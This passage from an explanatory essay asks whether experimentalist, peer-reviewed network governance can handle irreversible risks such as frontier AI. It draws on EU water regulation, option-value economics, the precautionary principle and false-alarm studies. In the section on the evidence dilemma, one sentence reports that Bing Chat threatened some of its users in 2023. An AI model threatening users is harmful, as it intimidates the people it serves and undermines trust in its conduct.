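# Can experimentalist network governance handle risks that require acting before evidence arrives?

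## What experimentalist and polycentric governance are

Experimentalist governance is a way of making public rules in which even the goals are provisional. Regulators, states and firms agree on a broad aim, pursue it by different means, compare the results, and revise the means or the aim. The question is whether it can also manage dangers that require action before anyone has proof of harm, and where a mistake may be irreversible. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, makes the question urgent.

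The theory of experimentalist governance comes from a fairly small circle of scholars. Charles Sabel of Columbia Law School has contributed to most of it, working with Jonathan Zeitlin on the European Union, with William Simon on American law and public services, and with Gráinne de Búrca and Robert Keohane on international regimes. Much of the theory began as description. Sabel and Zeitlin looked at how the EU regulated electricity, medicines, workplace safety and a dozen other fields, found a similar pattern in each, and named it.

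### The cycle

De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, break the pattern into five steps:

1. The people and organisations with a stake in a matter talk it over until they broadly share a view of the problem.
2. They agree on a framework whose goals are open-ended.
3. Local units, the bodies that apply the framework in their own way, carry it out with wide discretion to fit it to local conditions. A local unit can be a state, a regulator or a firm.
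4. The local units report continuously on what they did and what came of it, and their peers review the results.
5. The participants re-examine goals and practices at regular intervals and change them in light of the review.

Then the cycle starts again. The three authors regard this as an ideal type that real regimes only approach, but they don't count an arrangement as experimentalist if it lacks any of the five steps.

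*Learning from Difference* (Sabel and Zeitlin 2007) gives an earlier definition, whose four elements fit easily with the five steps. Member states and EU institutions jointly set framework goals (step two, with step one taken for granted). Lower-level units are free to pursue these goals in their own way (step three). In return, they report regularly and undergo peer review that compares them with others using different means (step four). The people who set the goals and procedures revise them (step five) and bring in newcomers whose views have come to seem indispensable.

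The older version makes it clearer that the parties also agree at the outset on measures of progress, which they need in order to compare results and can revise just as they can revise the goal. It also makes it clearer that local units get autonomy on the condition that they account for how they use it.

Sabel and Zeitlin also insist that the four elements are functions, not institutions. A council of regulators, an agency or a formal review exercise can do the monitoring, and a single body may perform several functions. To tell whether a regime is experimentalist, one therefore has to check whether somebody performs each function, because the names of its institutions don't show this.

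### Why anyone cooperates, and who answers to whom

In ordinary public accountability, a legislature sets a goal, an agency carries it out, and the legislature checks whether the agency did as it was told. This requires someone who knows the goal precisely enough to recognise a departure from it. Sabel and Zeitlin argue that in much of modern regulation nobody does, because the participants discover what the problem is by trying to solve it. Overseers cannot judge a local unit's performance by a rule that the performance may lead everyone to change.

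Their alternative is to require the local unit to show how it weighed the effects on others, explain its choice, and face challenge in court and, preferably, periodic review by its peers. Peers have the knowledge to judge the explanation. An official who has spent ten years trying to get nitrates out of a river can tell whether a colleague abroad is giving a sound reason or an excuse, and a minister usually can't. Peer review also spreads what the local units have learned and disciplines them, because an unconvincing answer is embarrassing in front of people who know the work.

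Embarrassment may be too weak. Sabel and Zeitlin concede that peer review alone can end up producing recommendations that everyone ignores, or become a ritual in which participants make their figures look better than they are. Their remedy is the penalty default, an outcome that nobody in the regime wants and that follows if the parties do not cooperate.

The term "penalty default" comes from contract law, where Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced it in 1989. Suppose a contract does not specify what a seller owes when a failed delivery causes the buyer an unusually large loss. A court could fill the gap with whatever most parties would have agreed to. Ayres and Gertner pointed out that a term most parties would *not* have chosen can work better, because it forces one party to disclose information. If the law makes sellers liable only for foreseeable losses, a buyer who could lose an unusual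 amount has to tell the seller and bargain for cover.

Regulators can use the same device, a penalty default, on a larger scale. A penalty default is a solution so clumsy that the parties will do serious work to avoid it, whereas in ordinary bargaining under the eye of the state, officials could impose a tolerable solution if the parties failed. From 1998 the European Commission brought national energy regulators, ministries, grid operators, traders and consumer groups together twice a year in the Florence Forum to work out how a common electricity market should run. When the talks were at risk of stalling, the Commission signalled that it might use its antitrust, merger and state aid powers instead. In Sabel and Zeitlin's account, the threat worked because competition law, which operates case by case and after the fact, could never have produced the detailed rules the forum was drafting.

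The sanction need not come from a government with authority over the parties. De Burca and colleagues count trade sanctions, such as those behind the ozone treaty, as a penalty default, and they allow that consumer boycotts can have a similar effect. They say experimentalist regimes "frequently" have a penalty default behind them, but they do not include it in the five defining steps.

### One full turn of the cycle: Europe's water

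Sabel and Zeitlin (2012), in *Experimentalist Governance*, illustrate the design with the EU's Water Framework Directive. A directive is an EU law that binds member states to a result but lets them choose how to reach it. Until 2000, EU water law included seven detailed directives from the 1970s, each on a separate matter such as dangerous substances or water for fish. After years of negotiation in which industry and environmental groups played a large part, legislators replaced the seven with one broad framework.

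The framework's goal is "good status". Under the consolidated text of *Directive 2000/60/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2000), a river or lake has good status when both its ecological and its chemical status are at least good. Groundwater needs good chemical status and enough water. Member states were to aim to achieve this within 15 years. Chemical status is judged against concentration limits. Ecological status concerns the structure and functioning of ecosystems, and the legislators left many of the methods and values for judging it to be worked out during implementation.

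Member states' discretion starts with dividing their territory into river basin districts, which follow the flow of water rather than administrative borders, and naming an authority for each. The authority then draws up a management plan. IEEP's *Water Framework Directive* (2022) explains that the plan takes in the EU's existing water rules, identifies the human pressures that could still keep the water from good status, and leads to a programme of measures suited to those pressures. A basin polluted by fertiliser can therefore end up with very different measures from one full of dams. A state may take longer than 15 years to reach good status if doing so in that time is technically infeasible, disproportionately expensive or prevented by natural conditions, but only if the water gets no worse in the meantime. For Mayotte, a French island in the Indian Ocean, the legislators moved the deadline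 to December 2021.

Reporting follows a six-year cycle. The first plans date from 2009 and the first revision was due in 2015, according to LIFE Albufera, a wetland project in Valencia. Member states send their plans and monitoring programmes to the Commission, which publishes progress reports with scoreboards.

Most of the comparing happens in the Common Implementation Strategy, a body that the directive's drafters did not provide for. The Commission and the national water directors, who head water policy in each country, agreed to set it up in May 2001. Its working groups write technical guidance, including the indicators and values that define "good". A coordination group checks their work, and the water directors meet twice a year to steer the whole process. The guidance builds on existing national practice, is not binding, and can be updated. But Sabel and Zeitlin note that the Commission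 and the member states can give it legal force through a committee procedure, as they did with the rules on national reporting.

Revision happens at every level. The participants review the Common Implementation Strategy every two years and have reorganised it as a result. Legislators have amended the directive eight times, most recently on 30 March 2026. WaterTechOnline's *Council of the European Union adopts wastewater discharge directives* (2026) reported that, by then, data gathered under the directive showed 46% of the EU's surface waters and 24% of its groundwater failing the existing quality standards. The 2026 act adds PFAS, the industrial "forever chemicals", and, for the first time, pharmaceuticals to the pollutants regulators look for. It also introduces trigger values based on the effects of a pollutant or group of pollutants, whereas regulators had previously relied on the concentration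 of each.

Member states have until 2039 to meet the new standards, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council endorses directive strengthening protection of surface water and groundwater* (2026). In *EU Council adopts improved water quality standards* (2026), the European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups, welcomed the regulation of new pollutants but complained that the same act weakens the directive. The cycle does not guarantee that a revision will tighten the rules.

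### Polycentric governance

Polycentric governance is an older and looser relative of experimentalist governance, in which many overlapping, partly independent centres make rules and no single one is in charge. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren applied the word "polycentric" to American metropolitan areas in 1961, when reformers regarded the many small municipalities as chaotic and wanted to merge them. The three replied that formally independent centres may still work as a system if they compete, make contracts with one another and can settle disputes, though whether they do is an empirical question.

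Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent decades studying how people govern public services and shared resources. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police forces in several American cities and found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. She then turned to common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and groundwater, where it is hard to keep users out and each user leaves less for the rest. Among the 229 irrigation systems in Nepal on which her group assembled data, those run by farmers generally did better than those run by the government. In the long-lived systems she studied around the world, users helped write the rules, monitored one another, and punished first offences lightly.

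Experimentalists share Ostrom's respect for local knowledge and her doubts about solutions imposed from above. De Burca and colleagues say the two approaches differ in the role of the centre. In Ostrom's successful cases, the centre almost disappears, much of what the users know stays unspoken, and cooperation rests on tit for tat. In an experimentalist regime, the centre pools information, organises the peer review, and occasionally uses the penalty default. Local units must state their reasons and defend their results by agreed measures.

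Experimentalist and polycentric governance are both forms of network governance, in which linked public and private bodies, rather than a single hierarchy, make the rules. A polycentric system, however, can exist without a common goal, a duty to report or a date for revision, so twenty regulators with unconnected rulebooks are polycentric but not yet experimentalist.

### Three other neighbours

Adaptive management, a school of environmental policy, also has managers learn from their own measures. De Burca and colleagues object that it treats learning as disembodied, or as a stylised version of the scientific method. It leaves out who must report to whom and what happens when a local unit's results are poor. The experimentalist cycle is largely an answer to those questions.

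Experimentalist governance and voluntary self-regulation, in which firms write and police their own standards, both give firms a lot of freedom. Experimentalist governance also requires participants to expose their results to comparison and gives outsiders a role in setting and revising the goals. A company that publishes a code of conduct and reviews it privately meets neither condition. Private parties can run an experimentalist regime, however. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, give the example of the Forest Stewardship Council, which began certifying sustainable timber in the early 1990s after governments had failed to agree on a forest convention.

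Under fixed uniform rules, the centre decides what everyone must do, and officials check that they do it. Experimentalist regimes also have binding rules, but they handle departures from them differently. *Democratic Experimentalism* (Sabel and Simon, 2017) describes "rolling rule regimes", in which front-line staff are told to depart from a rule when following it would defeat its purpose. They must report the departure, which triggers a review, and if the reviewers agree with them, the organisation rewrites the rule. A conventional bureaucracy punishes or ignores the departure and learns nothing from it.

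### Why its advocates think it suits uncertainty

Sabel and Simon use "uncertainty" to mean something stronger than risk, the inability to anticipate future states of the world, let alone put probabilities on them. They trace the remedy to the American philosopher John Dewey, who wanted governments to treat policies as working hypotheses and revise them as their consequences became known.

Sabel and Zeitlin name two conditions that make experimentalist governance politically practical. The first is that policy-makers recognise that they do not know how to reach their declared goals. The second is that no single actor is strong enough to impose a solution without regard to the others. If someone knows the answer or can dictate one, there is little reason to do the work of reporting and review. If no one can do either, the parties cannot be sure which position serves them, so haggling over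 fixed positions makes less sense and a joint search becomes more attractive.

Their 2011 paper claims several advantages over uniform rules in such conditions. Local units can fit a general goal to circumstances the centre knows little about. Because they try different things at the same time and measure them in the same way, each can learn from the others' attempts as well as its own. The goals and methods are provisional, so the parties can correct one round's mistakes in the next. However, De Burca and colleagues themselves doubt that the approach will thrive where the parties are in sharp conflict over who gets what, no effective penalty default is available, and a poor response could be costly and irreversible.

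## When it pays to act before the evidence is in

Whether experimentalist governance can cope with an irreversible danger depends largely on how much time there is to act and how much the people responsible need.

### Lead time and response time

Lead time is the time between the last moment when action can still prevent a harm and the harm itself. A loaded oil tanker needs several kilometres to stop, so the captain's last chance to avoid a rock comes well before the collision. Response time is the time a regime needs to notice a danger, agree on a measure and make it take effect.

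The regime must notice the warning sign, agree on a measure and put it into effect before that last moment. Suppose the first warning sign appears ten years before a harm whose lead time is six years. The regime then has four years. If it needs one year to notice the sign, two to agree on a measure and two to put it into effect, the measure comes a year too late, even though it takes effect five years before the harm occurs.

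A regime that waits for a harm to occur before acting cannot prevent that harm, though it may do better next time if there is one.

Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019) express the rule as a formula in *Climate tipping points*. They define an emergency as p × D × τ / T, where p is the probability of a bad outcome, D the damage, τ the reaction time after an alert and T the time left to intervene. If τ / T is greater than one, "we have lost control". For climate change, they took the reaction time to be the time needed to reach net zero emissions, which they put at 30 years at best. They thought the time left to prevent tipping might already have shrunk towards zero, but still expected people to keep some control over how fast the damage builds up.

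The ratio τ / T in this formula is more useful than the product. The product keeps rising after the ratio passes one, when nobody can prevent the outcome and the money would do more good limiting the damage. T is also often the quantity people know least about.

Any of the three parts of response time can be the slow one. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee describes how regulators acted promptly on three chemicals, including vinyl chloride, after four to seven cases of very rare cancers or of sperm loss. The harm was so unusual that doctors or the victims themselves spotted it. Smoking causes a common disease and had a rich industry behind it, and governments acted on what scientists knew about lung cancer only after more than 40 years of research and public argument. With influenza, the difficulty has been getting the measure to people. According to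 Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, American health services had given only about a quarter of their vaccine doses when massive outbreaks began in 1957.

### What waiting is worth

Economists who study decisions under risk and uncertainty distinguish two kinds of irreversibility. One is harm that nobody can undo at an acceptable cost within the lifetimes of those affected. The other is money spent on prevention that nobody can recover, as when a company builds a treatment plant for a pollutant that turns out to be harmless.

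*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate article by Claude Henry the same year showed that a cost-benefit calculation changes when a decision is irreversible and the decision-maker may learn more later. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that its owners could clear for farming. They know what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, since it might contain valuable genetic material. If they clear it now, they can't reverse the decision, but if they keep it for a year and learn its value, they can then decide whether to clear it.

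In the OECD's illustrative figures, keeping a forest yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it proves ordinary, while clearing it after a year yields 140 either way. Owners who commit to keeping the forest for good therefore get 320 or 60, whereas owners who wait and learn can keep a valuable forest and clear an ordinary one, so they get 320 or 140.

Option value is the gain from being able to choose after learning. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as

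E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where A and B are the second-period benefits of developing and not developing, and E stands for the expected value. In words, it is the average of the best choices minus the best of the average choices. It can never be negative, and it does not depend on anyone being averse to risk. It also disappears if the decision-maker learns nothing in the meantime. Fisher stresses that postponement has value only because people learn by waiting.

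### Waiting, trying and betting: a worked example

Suppose a new technology yields 10 a year for two years and has a 10% chance of doing irreversible damage of 200. Any damage occurs in the first year of use. The table compares five courses of action.

| Choice in year one | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Full use for both years | 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 200 | 0 |
| Wait while laboratory work settles the question | 0 + 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
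| Wait and learn nothing | the better of 0 and 10 − 0.1 × 200 | 0 |
| One-tenth trial, if damage shrinks with scale | 1 − 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 | 8 |
| One-tenth trial, if any trial can cause the whole damage | 1 − 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 10 | −10 |

Waiting for the laboratory's result means giving up the first year's yield of 10. In nine cases out of ten, the laboratory clears the technology and people earn 10 in the second year. In the tenth case they never use it, so the expected value of waiting is 9. If the laboratory learns nothing, people face the same gamble a year later with only one year's yield to gain. Their best choice is then not to use the technology, which leaves them with 0, the same as the expected value of full use from the start.

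The experimentalist's choice is a small trial. At a tenth of full scale, the technology yields 1 in the first year. If the damage shrinks in proportion, the expected damage is 2. Because the trial also shows whether full use is safe, its total value is 8. That is slightly worse than laboratory work but much better than nothing, so the trial is the right choice when only real-world use can show whether the technology is safe. The trial should be as small as possible while still showing this. At one hundredth of full scale, it is worth 8.9.

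The calculation changes if any trial can cause the whole damage, as it might with an organism that spreads after release. The trial still yields only 1 but now risks the full 200, so its value falls to minus 10. (This assumes that people withdraw the technology once it has done its damage. Continuing to use it would recover 1.) Making the trial smaller no longer helps, because that reduces the yield but not the danger. Trials help only when their harm is bounded, meaning that limiting a trial's size, place or duration also limits the damage.

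The example sets the probability of damage at exactly 10%, but under uncertainty nobody has such a figure. Regulators can instead calculate the probability at which waiting and full use are worth the same. With these yields, waiting for the laboratory is better than full use whenever the chance of damage is above roughly 5%, so regulators only have to judge whether the chance is above or below that. If it were 3%, full use would be worth 14 and waiting 9.7. Option value is a reason to wait, but a large enough benefit from immediate use can outweigh it.

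### When the harm grows during the delay

Waiting a year does no harm in the example because nobody is using the technology. But many dangers continue while people study them. The OECD cites climate change, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but also allows irreversible warming to continue.

Suppose there is still a 10% chance of damage of 200, but industry already uses the technology, and a one-time, unrecoverable expense of 12 would make it safe. Acting now costs 12. Waiting a year for research, and spending the 12 only if the danger proves real, has an expected cost of 1.2 if the measure still comes in time and 20 if it comes too late. Waiting is cheaper as long as the chance of being too late is below about 57%.

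So the timing rule matters for the economics too. A government that can put a measure into effect within months of a research result can wait for it, but one that needs five years may have to spend the money before the result arrives.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, argues that when pollutants accumulate, people who expect to learn more may want to emit less today, to avoid lasting damage, or to invest less in pollution control, to avoid buying equipment that turns out to be useless. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, combines both effects in one model of when to adopt a policy. Neither effect is always larger, but Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, notes that the economic effect, the risk of wasted investment, is often the larger one, which favours weaker or later measures.

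Sims counts political inflexibility, along with sunk costs, as part of the economic effect. A rule that legislators can rarely repeal is like a plant that nobody can resell. Experimentalist regimes therefore have an advantage in acting early. If their rules are provisional and have a review date, a mistaken measure costs less, and regulators can reasonably act on weaker evidence. The advantage applies only to the rule, since a review date does not return money firms have already spent on complying.

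### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this problem in AI policy the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The abilities of AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policy-makers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

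The 2025 edition, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), went further and warned that waiting could "make mitigation impossible", for instance after a sudden leap in abilities. Acting early can entrench a bad rule, which is a form of sunk cost, and waiting can leave no time for mitigation, so either choice can be irreversible.

Some researchers and politicians respond by asking for strong evidence before policy-makers take strong measures. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that policy-makers should commit heavily only when the risks meet a high standard of evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom of California gave a similar reason that September for vetoing SB 1047, a bill on the dangers of advanced AI models.

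Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that setting too high a standard of evidence for acting makes evidence harder to get. They also think the existing evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose, and after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, Microsoft dealt with the faults but never published a report on what caused them. Researchers can measure only some effects in a laboratory. And there is no record of an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes were one reason engineers neglected the warnings. Casper et al. add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more proof to delay regulation.

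Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by making them register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, since these produce the missing understanding. They list 15 goals for process regulation, from government AI institutes to protection for whistleblowers. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the EU had a law in place that made developers report incidents.

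Option value supports Casper and colleagues here. In the worked example, waiting is worth 9 if people learn something and 0 if they don't. A reporting duty imposes little burden, legislators can withdraw it, and it may help people learn while they wait. Some critics complain that the 15 goals would burden companies, but Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. Critics also fear that the information would lead to stricter rules later, which Casper and colleagues say would happen only if it persuaded people.

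Process rules collect evidence but stop nothing, and these replies don't address that weakness. If a danger gives little warning, the regulator may receive excellent reports too late to use them. The argument allows governments to postpone substantive rules while understanding is poor, so it doesn't settle what they should do when there is too little time for understanding to improve.

Another way to shorten the wait is to accept other kinds of evidence. Bommasani and colleagues want policy-makers to count simulations, stress tests and comparisons with past cases as well as observed harm. They point out that we can know a nuclear weapon would be devastating without seeing one explode. That works for nuclear weapons because the physics is well understood. But they describe the science of evaluating AI as immature, and the experts whose views they summarise place large-scale harm anywhere from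 months to decades away.

### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and environmental policy-makers were arguing about early action long before AI became a concern. The precautionary principle, which holds that governments should guard against serious dangers before science has proved them, took legal shape in German environmental policy in the 1980s. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which forbids governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Stirling (2016) notes in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* that more states have accepted this version than any other.

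This weak form removes one excuse for delay, but it does not oblige anyone to act, and the measures must still be worth their cost. The strong form reverses the burden of proof, so that whoever wants to carry on an activity has to show that it is safe.

Critics say the Rio wording is vague because it does not define "serious". Stirling replies that other legal principles, such as proportionality, are just as open to interpretation and also need detailed procedures before they can be used. He also rejects the charge that precaution blocks innovation, arguing that it steers innovation towards other routes and applies equally to every option, including doing nothing.

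Taken that way, the principle is fair, but it doesn't settle what to do. In the late 1970s, scientists found that nitrites in cured meat react in the body to form substances that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, so American regulators faced danger whether they banned nitrites or left them alone. Hansen and Tickner count only seven botulism outbreaks from commercially cured meat in the United States and Canada since 1899. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture kept nitrites legal but ordered producers to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of official monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the suspect substances.

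The strong form can block useful technology, as the worked example shows. If no laboratory can prove the technology safe, a regulator who insists on proof will never allow it, which gives a value of 0. That is a good decision if any trial could cause the whole damage, because a trial would then be worth minus 10. But if a smaller trial would cause less damage, the regulator gives up the 8 that a small trial would have brought. And if the chance of damage is really 3%, the public loses the 14 that full use would have been worth. Reversing the burden of proof makes most sense where harm is unbounded, and a regulator who applies it to everything will forbid many useful trials.

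### How often early alarms are false

The drawbacks of precaution depend on how often the suspected danger turns out not to exist. For a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often this happens, building on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They defined a false alarm as a case in which regulators took measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the activity did not pose it.

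Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, followed up references and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation. Most came from a few authors, including the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who defended trial and error as the better route to safety. For each case, Hansen and Tickner consulted reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national reviews, and then journal articles if there was nothing else.

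About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, among them acid rain. In another third the science was unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms on which no regulator had acted, cases in which the critics had looked at only one of several hazards, or trade-offs between two risks, like the one over nitrites. Four false alarms remained:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease, southern corn leaf blight, to cause heavy losses again.
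- From 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but, as scientists later agreed, not in people.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- The US Food and Drug Administration was slow to allow the irradiation of food to kill germs.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments ignored, and that fear of false alarms is no reason to hold back. The review does not fully support this. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised the 2007 version for calling highly uncertain risks real. For example, it treated disputed statistical associations as known causes, and regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. Cox argued that, by such criteria, even a risk that does not exist could be classed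 as real.

The definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because harmlessness is difficult to prove and undecided cases don't count as false alarms. Excessive regulation of small but real risks doesn't count either, although it is much of what critics complain about. The definition leaves out scares that change people's behavior without any regulation, too. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, but Hansen and Tickner exclude the case because no government restricted the vaccine.

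The figure of four out of 88 also doesn't show what share of precautionary measures were needless. The 88 cases were collected from complaints, not from a list of precautionary measures, so the figure is only the share of complaints that held up. Nor was there a similar search for ignored warnings. The cases do show that the critics' favourite examples are mostly poor ones.

Of the four, the swine flu programme is the most instructive about timing. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a strain resembling the 1918 influenza, and one died. Three theories about influenza cycles, all current at the time, pointed to an epidemic the following winter. By the end of March President Ford had asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone. About 40 million people, out of a planned 200 million, were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme. By mid-December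 they had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among the vaccinated. Federal, state and local agencies spent more than $124 million on the programme, and the federal government paid another $83 million in compensation.

Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was plainly wrong, given what scientists knew and the lives at stake. But one member of the advisory committee had suggested making and storing the vaccine, then injecting people only when there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. If no epidemic came, the money for the doses would still have been lost, but nobody would have suffered side effects from a vaccine they didn't need. The head of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues discussed the idea during a break and dropped it because they thought distributing the doses would take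 so long that many people would fall ill first.

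## The argument that learning by trial comes too late

Four premises make up the case against using experimentalist governance for irreversible dangers:

1. The regime revises its goals and methods in the light of reported results.
2. For some dangers, the first clear result is the disaster itself, or it arrives after the last chance to act.
3. The penalty default needs political will, and political will usually needs evidence.
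4. Where many local units decide for themselves, the least careful one can cause the harm for everybody.

The regime therefore acts too late.

The argument covers only dangers that fit the second premise. A river that slowly fills with fertiliser doesn't fit, because people can watch the water getting worse and can usually clean it up. The argument also doesn't show that a different kind of regime would act sooner, since ordinary governments took more than 40 years to deal with smoking. Each premise also faces a serious objection.

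### Results other than harm

Results drive revision in an experimentalist regime by definition, since peer review and regular revision are among the five steps that define one. But local units can report results other than harm, such as a failed test, a near miss or a departure from a rule. Forecasts can also count as results. Under the ozone treaty, the model case of De Burca and colleagues, governments reassess the controls every four years using current scientific and technical information.

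This helps only if there is something to report and somebody willing to report it. De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2013) point out in *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* that subordinates in a hierarchy tend to keep quiet about rules that don't work, because they want to show that they comply. De Burca et al. think experimentalist regimes do better, since local units have enough freedom to report defects and try alternatives. Still, a company that has to describe its near misses to its regulator and competitors has its own reasons to keep quiet.

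### Trial without error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected to the conclusion, often drawn from the second premise, that nobody should run a trial that might go badly wrong. His letter to the journal *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), is dated 1 April 1979, a few days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In it he says that the accident had not refuted his article "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All".

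Aaron Wildavsky used "trial without error" to describe a rule that forbids any trial without a guarantee against error. Since nobody knows beforehand how a new thing will turn out, the rule forbids everything new, and he thought it would have blocked the steam engine. He also held that the rule makes people less safe. First models are unreliable, and their makers and users find the faults by running them, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected. Preventing every imaginable harm also uses up money and skill that people will need when something unexpected happens.

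Wildavsky contrasted resilience, the ability to cope with the unexpected after it happens, with anticipation, which means preventing harm beforehand. In an entry on risk for Econlib, an online economics library, he and Adam Wildavsky write that anticipation requires knowing what kind of harm to expect, how probable it is and which remedies work without making things worse. Often nobody knows all this. Resilience needs less foresight but plenty of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organisation.

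But resilience needs survivors with resources left. Wildavsky wrote that a second generation of a technology cannot learn from the first if there never was a first. He meant this as an argument against bans, but it applies just as well to a first generation that does irreparable damage. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accept that where the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. But they worried that a society could exhaust itself this way, because the disasters people can imagine are limitless. In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous ones. He held much the same position ten years later in *Searching for Safety*, his main book on the subject, agreeing that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm but maintaining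 that resilience is usually better.

So Wildavsky and the people who use the timing argument differ mainly over how many dangers allow no recovery. Martin Katzman of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in a largely admiring review of the book, noted that pessimists could say it was still too early to judge nuclear weapons, genetically engineered microbes and chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals the ozone treaty controls. He recommended anticipation for familiar technologies whose accidents are not catastrophic, and resilience for unfamiliar ones, whose accidents are hard to foresee. He gave no separate advice on technologies that are both unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic, although the second premise matters most for these.

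Limiting a trial's size, place or duration partly avoids this difficulty. Such limits protect people even against harms that nobody has thought of, so they require much less foresight than Wildavsky's kind of anticipation. But someone still has to know that the harm will stay within the limits. Wildavsky's case for trial and error is strong only when smaller trials do less damage, so it fails in the worked example above.

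Both sides of this dispute now argue about AI. In 2024 a writer for AEI, an American think tank, used Wildavsky's book to argue against SB 1047, the California bill. Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI places "permissionless innovation" at one end of the current debate and proof of safety before development at the other.

### Threats that need evidence

Some support for the third premise comes from advocates of the experimentalist approach. Sabel and Victor (2016), in *Making the Paris Process More Effective*, note that a penalty default typically follows persistent failure to provide information or to use it in good faith. Persistent failure takes time to establish. They also say that joint problem-solving needs at least a thin consensus that the problem exists and is urgent. There may be no such consensus about a danger that is not yet apparent.

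However, political will can form quickly, on evidence well short of proof. De Burca, Keohane and Sabel observed in 2013 that new information can mobilise the public and set off a cascade that exposes previously invulnerable parties to a penalty default. In one of their examples, campaigners raised the alarm about tuna boats that set their nets around dolphins, and helped to get a marine mammal protection law through the US Congress. But dolphins were already dying in the nets, so even this cascade began with visible harm. A regime that relies on public alarm also cannot control when that alarm arises.

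A better objection is that the power to punish may already exist for some other reason. The European Commission already had antitrust powers when it threatened the electricity industry with them, and it didn't need to make a new case that electricity was an urgent problem. But the threat only had to be unwelcome, since no disaster was approaching while the parties talked. When the danger is irreversible, the default must also keep people safe during the talks. Exclusion from a market can do this if it stops the dangerous activity, but a fine for missing a deadline cannot.

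### Many decision-makers

Wildavsky's letter also contains the best reply to the fourth premise. He distrusted the single response that large organisations promote, which he thought "likely to be as wrong as it is late", and preferred to spread risks. He wanted the country to have several energy sources so that it would not be helpless if one failed, and he said he would want to limit nuclear power if it ever came to dominate the industry.

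Spreading decisions among several states can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on how many failures it takes to cause one. Suppose a single regulator has a 10% chance of failing to control a danger. If five states regulate it instead, each with the same independent chance of failing, the chance of disaster is one in 100,000 when all five must fail, but about 41% when one failure is enough. Energy supply resembles the first case, because other sources make up for one that fails, while an organism that spreads after release from any one laboratory resembles the second.

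Several regulators can still be useful in the second case if any one of them can raise the alarm and the resulting measure binds them all. If each of five regulators has a 10% chance of overlooking the danger, the chance that all five overlook it is again one in 100,000, provided their mistakes are independent. If they all rely on the same faulty test, they overlook the danger together, and the chance returns to 10%.

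It also requires a way to bind states that refuse to cooperate. Sabel and Victor recommend trade measures against countries that don't make comparable efforts on climate, though they admit it is not easy to make these compatible with World Trade Organization rules. Such measures work best on countries that depend on trade with the rest.

### The limits its authors set

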